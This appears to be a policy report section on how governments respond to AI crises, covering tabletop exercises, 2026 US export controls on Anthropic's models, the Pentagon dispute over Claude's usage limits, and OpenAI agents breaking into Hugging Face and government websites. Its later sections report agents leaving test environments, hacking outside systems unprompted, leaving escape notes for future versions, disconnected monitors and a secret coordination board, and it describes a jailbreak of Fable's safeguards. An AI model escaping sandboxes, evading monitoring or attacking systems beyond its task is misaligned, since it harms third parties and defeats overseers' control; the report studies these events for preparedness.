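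RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and plans that players wanted, so they were bound to produce a list of things the government lacked. The details are more informative than the length of the list. It is worrying, for example, that a group including former principals couldn't say whether the United States was able to shut down selected machines. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, another RAND report (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), urges policymakers to establish a framework for such decisions because they should expect malicious actors to use AI in cyberattacks.

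### What a two-hour game leaves out

RAND writes both turns of its games in advance, so the players' first decisions can't change what happens next. A group that sent forces towards the Taiwan Strait would never find out how Beijing reacted. The games can therefore show that players are considering a dangerous response, but not whether it would start a war.

Nobody in the Robot Insurgency game played the president either. The players made recommendations, which a real president could reject because of an election, a personal grudge or advice from someone outside the room. The players may also have understood AI better than a typical cabinet, since RAND looked for officials who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it. They also had a subject-matter expert to brief them and no responsibility for real deaths.

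Girven describes the aim of the games as preparedness rather than prediction, and they are much better suited to preparedness. If the government has no plan for shutting down infected machines, it will lack one whoever is president. But the fact that four groups recommended cooperation with China doesn't mean a real president would probably choose it.

### When the AI is a prize

The players in Robot Insurgency had no reason to want the rogue agents to succeed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which the players faced a harder choice. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

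Given the same news, players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow China's programme or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. These opposite recommendations are much what Sears's account of macrosecuritisation would predict. Players also often suggested investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some considered giving the companies access to classified data, all of which would involve the government in AI without making it any safer.

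The amount of time players thought they had also mattered. Those who believed that the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Doing so would help with the *time* assumption, but those procedures give other officials a chance to object.

Other games have produced similar races. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator decided that the export ban would have this effect, so the game is better evidence of what the American team wanted to do than of how China would respond.

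Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on a larger record, 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. They report that AI races were destabilising, that cooperation between countries was crucial for reducing catastrophic risk, and that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Because they ran the games, they saw many more groups than any player did, but they also helped create the conditions in which the groups made their choices.

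European officials faced a different conflict of interest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring the first company was no longer enough.

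Officials could not have acted against the company without admitting that the government had failed to oversee it and harming a business they considered strategically important. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the company chose to tell them. A government AGI project like the one Aschenbrenner expects might give officials better information, but it would also give them more reason to protect the project from criticism.

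The European groups had no agreed threshold for when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This is a problem for the *notice* assumption. Every player knew something was wrong, but they couldn't agree whether it was serious enough for emergency action.

Agencies have more experience with disease outbreaks, which were the subject of ten exercises with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. Several governments and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.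 That would help doctors contain an outbreak, but much of the benefit would come after the virus had escaped.

### Secrets and contacts between rivals

Players who say they would cooperate with a rival may behave differently when rivals are in the game. Red Horizon 2018, an exercise described by Harvard's Davis Center, had separate teams for the United States, China, Russia and NATO. An AI incident nicknamed Skynet brought the American players close to starting a nuclear war. They kept it secret, and the other teams noticed nothing unusual in the negotiations and learned of the incident only in the final debrief. One game can't show how often this would happen, but it shows why a back channel might go unused even if one existed.

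A game in which Americans play the Chinese leadership mostly shows what Americans believe about China. An exercise in Dalian, China, on 24 August 2026 improved on this slightly by bringing together participants from a dozen economies. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) held it alongside a meeting of officials from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Luo and Miailhe (2026), who belong to PECC's Chinese and French Pacific committees, report that about forty people from governments, businesses, universities and think tanks worked in two groups on whom to call when an AI disruption crosses borders. Setting up the back channel that RAND's players wanted would raise the same practical question. But a mixed group at an economic forum is very different from Chinese and American security officials, who have secrets to protect.

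Governments also run their own exercises but usually publish little about them. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held what Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls the first federal exercise on an AI attack, but CISA didn't disclose the scenario. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a later US Army exercise in more detail. An adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could defend them, and players looked for AI tools that would give the defenders an advantage. Breaking Defense, which appears to describe the same exercise, reports that executives from 14 technology companies took part. The scenario involved a hostile state whose AI worked as intended rather than a loss of control, though agencies may practise for that in secret.

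### The Ottawa workshop

Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, took a broader approach in March 2025. It joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, in holding a one-day workshop for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, set out the five versions of 2030 that the group considered:

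| AI by 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Little better than today, and easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced but below AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
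| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

The workshop's organisers recommended preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. They also suggested that governments consider rules for predictable sabotage, citing MAIM, and advised countries without leading AI companies to prepare agreements that the larger powers could join later.

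Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute these recommendations to discussion at the workshop, but warn that their report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organisation. The organisers also chose the scenarios partly to draw attention to neglected risks. The willingness of some intelligence officials to spend a day discussing a global halt is therefore weak evidence that their agencies would support one.

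### What experts expect governments to do

RAND has also asked experts what governments might do about catastrophic AI risks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

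The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most categories were feasible. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

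This forecast is pessimistic about early action by Washington, but the experts were assessing policies meant to change developers' incentives. A government can issue emergency orders without a comprehensive policy. As Leicht noted, American officials had delayed or restricted several leading models by the summer of 2026. The panel was also small, and it met during a change of administration, when federal policy was especially hard to predict.

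A newer and larger panel was more worried. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continued. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so that figure is too high, but it suggests that the experts counted many outcomes well short of human extinction as catastrophic.

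Neither panel tried to forecast whether a government would take over an AI company, so they don't test Aschenbrenner's prediction. They also don't settle whether a disaster would change the politics. The European officials thought the crisis in their game could bring the money and political will for lasting reforms. If it takes a crisis to make governments act, the RAND panel could be right that comprehensive measures are unlikely in normal times, and the first disaster would have to be small enough to leave time for the reforms.

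## How the US government used its legal powers over AI companies in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start its own AGI project. Other researchers predicted in 2024 that it would gain control of AI companies more gradually, by using one legal or commercial power after another without taking ownership. They called this soft nationalisation and listed thirteen kinds of power, or "levers", which the government could apply gently or harshly:

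| Lever | Gentle use | Harsh use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring important data | Officials stationed inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint work | Ordinary contracts | Merging AI teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | A list of major customers | The government as sole distributor |
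| Uses | Reports on how people use models | A ban on certain uses |
| Computing | A register of chips | State ownership of large data centres |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research | Secrecy for some findings | State ownership of inventions |
| Cybersecurity | Reports on break-ins | Compulsory audits by agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test systems | An off switch in federal hands |
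| Ownership | A minority stake | A complete buyout |
| Profits | Special taxes | A cap on investors' returns |

The forecasters thought a full government takeover was unlikely because several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and would resist fiercely. Officials might also fear that a takeover would lose America its lead, and a few measures short of one could give them most of what they wanted. One reader objected that contracts and monitoring are normal in many industries that nobody calls nationalised, and the forecasters agreed.

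They also predicted that Washington would not choose to slow frontier AI unless rivals such as China joined an agreement. If so, the government could gain a great deal of control over AI companies without slowing the race between them.

In 2026, the government used several of these powers against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Early in the year, the Pentagon tried to make the company remove limits on military use of its models, and in June the government forced two of them off the market.

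### Three days on the market

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave 12 American technology and financial firms access so that they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. It later gave access to many more organisations.

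On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards against hacking requests, to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed in detail.

Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threatened banks. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

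At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 pm.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted until Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and returned to the public the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, counts 18 days offline.

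The *means* and *time* assumptions held in this case. Lutnick didn't need a judge's approval or a vote in Congress, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter. Users reached Fable through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could cut them all off at once. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, people would have kept their copies and the letter would have achieved much less.

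The *notice* assumption held, with a lot of help from companies. The warning would probably have reached officials even if Jassy hadn't happened to have a call scheduled, since at least five other companies also contacted them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which gave officials some reason to take its warning seriously. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

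### Anthropic's account and the government's

Anthropic says it worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before release. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release date and heard no objection. At 1 pm on 12 June, an official called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified threat to national security.

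Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read some software and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that withdrawing every model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open process set out in law.

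Officials told Axios that they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the company had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem, and that the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity. The order, signed on 2 June, set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government.

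Both sides agree that Anthropic had a chance to withdraw the models voluntarily and didn't take it. They disagree about how much warning it received and how serious the danger was.

Most of the public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

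Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, so outsiders can't compare the government's evidence with the company's. Officials may also have been thinking more about the next jailbreak than this one. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before anyone released a model that powerful.

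If the order was a false alarm, it did much less harm than the false alarm over Iraq. Customers lost a product for 18 days and some security teams lost a useful tool, but Commerce could undo the order with another letter. Even so, companies that go through a few needless shutdowns may stop telling the government what they find.

### The National Security Agency as critic and customer

The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

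The government was concerned partly about foreign access to Mythos. Anthropic had given it a list of 111 organisations that would receive the model, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved the list. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

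The earlier dispute would help explain why the order restricted users by nationality. This is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same one, but it makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to keep the technology away from China.

The NSA was also using Anthropic's models, even though it is part of the Defense Department, which was trying to cut Anthropic off. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency had Mythos Preview. After the June order, which was meant to protect national security, some NSA analysts who test the government's own defences learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

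Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said of that testing that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Economist repeated the remark. Its defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. Mythos may still have done very well, but the public record doesn't show how well.

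Federal agencies were among the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. An agency that uses a model to find holes in its own networks has good reason to keep outsiders from using the model, but equally good reason to want it to remain available. Under the seven assumptions, this is a mild conflict between *means* and *restraint*.

### How an export law reached a chatbot

The government had no law written for this situation, so it adapted one that regulates trade in sensitive goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explain the reasoning, which went roughly like this:

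1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Under Commerce's regulations, officials can tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.
3. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
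4. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is a "deemed export".
5. Letting a foreigner use Fable or Mythos therefore counts as exporting the model.

Commerce had sent many such letters about computer chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that using one was not new, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Commerce had used a rule about spies in a few hostile countries to ban customers in Britain and Canada.

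The last step is the weakest. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers back without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce itself said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think the department doesn't have that power yet.

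Commerce could argue that access to a model can amount to getting the model, because a rival can use its answers for distillation, as Anthropic says Chinese companies have done. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary software in its finished form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay also points to an exception for widely distributed software and possible protection under the First Amendment.

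Some objections concern procedure. House members wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask whether it had followed the review process in the 2018 law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not done a review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

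The legal doubts did not slow compliance with the order, which Anthropic disagreed with but obeyed the same evening. A government can therefore use a doubtful legal power to get at least a few weeks of compliance, which might be enough in an emergency. Such a power would be a poor basis for a pause of several years, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would have time to challenge it in court.

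### The price of getting the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which will probably make Fable even harder to use for defending software, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office inside Commerce, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the center did find that of the old safeguards, the technical case for the order was weaker than the government's urgency suggested.

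Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. It agreed to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks, share intelligence about misuse, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the company's commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

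This is close to what soft nationalisation was supposed to look like. The Commerce Department applied one form of control harshly for 18 days, and Anthropic then accepted milder forms of several others. Government testers will see dangerous models earlier, which helps with *notice*. But the arrangement Lutnick made depends on letters and promises between Anthropic and the department, so a new commerce secretary could easily drop it.

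Other companies were also affected. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, whose identities officials knew, because the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted, and OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had already told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House.

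The administration may have been punishing Anthropic, but that can't be the whole explanation for the order, since it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness about security. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, so the earlier fight may have led officials to treat it more roughly than OpenAI.

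### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted new terms that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that mass surveillance would threaten people's privacy.

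The military had practical reasons to object. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records describe Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad made officials more worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. Many people would also rather have elected leaders than a private company decide how an army may fight.

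Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government orders. He also threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic's model, Claude, is essential to the armed forces and the second implies that it is too dangerous for them to use.

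In February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, the first time an American business had received that designation. The armed forces had to stop using Claude, and contractors couldn't use it in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two different results:

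| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful in August | Appeals judges upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that the company might mean well. But Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would do so again in ways that affected military work.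 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

Both decisions stand for now because the laws define a risk differently. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals judges delayed the effect of their ruling and that Anthropic is considering a further challenge.

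The appeals ruling doesn't force Anthropic to change Claude. The Pentagon, like any customer, may refuse a product that doesn't suit it, but the designation also restricts what other companies can use in their work for the Pentagon. Under the majority's reading, a limit that a developer adds for safety can count as a threat to national security. Other AI companies that want military contracts now have a reason to add fewer limits, including on weapons that act without human approval.

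The dispute is evidence against the *restraint* assumption, though the Pentagon was asking to use the technology more freely and had not tried to seize it. It also shows that the US government acts little like the single player in a game-theory model. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was telling judges that Claude endangered the military while the NSA was using Anthropic's best model and the Treasury was worrying about what that same model could do to banks.

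### Why training went on

Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted its controls. The June order had not required the company to stop developing AI. Its other models had stayed on sale throughout, and its American employees could keep training new ones.

Export law is a poor tool for stopping AI companies from training models, because Americans who train a model in an American data centre aren't sending anything abroad. It could apply to foreign employees who work directly with a model's weights. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, access to weights probably counts as a release of technology, so this would be a safer use of the law than barring foreign customers. A strict order could badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its best models for two weeks in June. But the remaining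 staff could continue the work. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the order might persuade Chinese-born researchers to return to China, which would strengthen the rival that officials were worried about.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company produce more than to making it produce less. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump cancelled that order in 2025. The reporting would have helped officials spot a dangerous project before anyone released the result, but would not have given them the power to stop it.

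Even Anthropic's proposed law focuses on blocking unsafe releases, which would be too late for a model that causes harm while its developers are still testing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a rule about foreign customers would not have stopped them.

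## How US agencies responded when AI agents broke into outside systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though no person had told them to. The incident was far smaller than the disasters in RAND's exercises, but it is the best evidence so far of whether US agencies would notice a loss of control, recognise it as one and respond in time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an agent that ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The agent tried to leave its isolated test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters account published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face contained the attack, announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and said that it had told law enforcement.

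OpenAI still didn't know that its own system was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity on their own network to the hacking tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

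The government therefore heard about the attack within days from the victim, Hugging Face, which called the FBI before OpenAI knew it had lost control of its agent. For about four days, the FBI had a report of an attack by an autonomous AI agent whose owner nobody had identified. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise found roughly the same position very difficult, though in this case the owner turned out to be a cooperative American company.

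There were warning signs before the July attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to probe the site for weaknesses, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* in The Straits Times. Reuters' sources said OpenAI staff had also found notes before the attack that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, explaining how to get free of the company's controls. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected.

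Reuters could not establish whether the notes or the disconnected monitors were related to the July attack, and warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. But OpenAI itself has said it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. An outside agency had even less chance of spotting the problem, because most of the signs were in OpenAI's private records.

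### Agents on government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in ways it had not expected. The incidents were minor. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes one agent that used login details it found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, and others that posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, on an online forum. An agent also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website.

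| Site | When the agents acted | Who found out | When the government concerned heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Education Department | 17 June | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | 25 September |
| Australian health statistics site | June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September |
| US Census Bureau and SEC | Summer | OpenAI's review and outside researchers | By late September |

The dates for the Education Department attempt come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), which also reports that Transluce does not confidently blame OpenAI for it. The Australian date comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a summary of AP reporting by the Russian news site The Insider. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patient records in Australia.

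The Education Department learned of the attempt to hack its website from a private research lab, 100 days after it happened. The attack was crude and unsuccessful, so the department may have had little reason to pay attention at the time. But an agency that can't tell an AI agent from an ordinary nuisance will also fail to notice when agents try the same attack on many sites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that government systems might face unintended intrusions by AI agents.

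OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and says it will keep notifying others as its review continues. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds that the company generally won't name them if they need protection. This is considerate towards the victims, but it leaves the public, and perhaps other agencies, relying on OpenAI's account of its own failures. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible public share sale, which gave it a financial reason to make the incidents sound minor. In several cases it acknowledged an incident only after outsiders had reported it.

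### What the FBI, CISA, the NSA and Congress did

The FBI declined to comment on Hugging Face's report, and Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

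Even a determined prosecutor might have had trouble with the case, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a debate over whether to use that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation against AI companies whose agents hack others. Because existing law may not give a clear answer, a police service that can respond within hours to a gang of hackers may not know what to do about a company whose software did the same thing by accident.

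Reuters' account of the break-in describes no action by CISA or the National Security Agency. Either agency may have helped without disclosing it, and the NSA in particular says little about its work. Private organisations carried out the publicly known investigation. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood. The outside researchers studied how the agents had used a secret message board to work together, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account takeovers in May fell outside that period, and Wiedermann-Moeller found them on his own. Government investigators with legal powers could have demanded the earlier records.

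Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, Axios reported. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes an interview in which Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the House AI caucus, called the activity on government websites "another example of a loss of human control." He added that developers need to align their models' values with human values. This supports the *right threat* assumption, because a senior member of the governing party identified the problem correctly, although one congressman's understanding does not amount to a policy.

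OpenAI took longer to see the problem this way. According to MeriTalk, it first treated the July attack mainly as a security incident, and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". After an ordinary break-in, investigators close the hole, cancel the stolen passwords and look for the culprit. Those steps don't change a model that will look for another hole the next time it has a hard task. Since the developer itself needed time to understand this, an agency whose job is to catch hackers could easily stop after those steps.

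### Companies and governments at different speeds

OpenAI's own pauses came sooner than most of the government's measures, though they were hardly immediate. Axios reported on 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI's public admission, that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models again. (AP linked this second pause to the activity on government websites.)

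The White House announced a voluntary safety accord 70 days after OpenAI's admission and a new AI task force five days later. The task force has 120 days to write its report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, more than six months after the admission.

Companies have an advantage because managers can stop their own computers without asking anyone, but they can also restart them just as freely. If a competitor released something better, a company would find it harder to abandon a government order than its own decision to stop.

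Slow procedures only partly explain the government's delay. In June, officials forced Fable and Mythos off the market within about a day, but those were products on sale, and the Commerce Department had a legal tool readily available. In July there was no product to withdraw, the attack was over before officials knew whose agents had carried it out, and the company responsible was cooperating. American agencies seem able to act quickly when their existing powers cover a danger, which only partly supports the *time* assumption.

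### What a 2024 study said the government would need

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI. It works through three hypothetical scenarios: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign theft of model weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. The loss-of-control scenario starts at a company that uses a new model to automate much of its AI research. Tests show that the model has dangerous abilities, but managers decide to use it internally anyway because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call.

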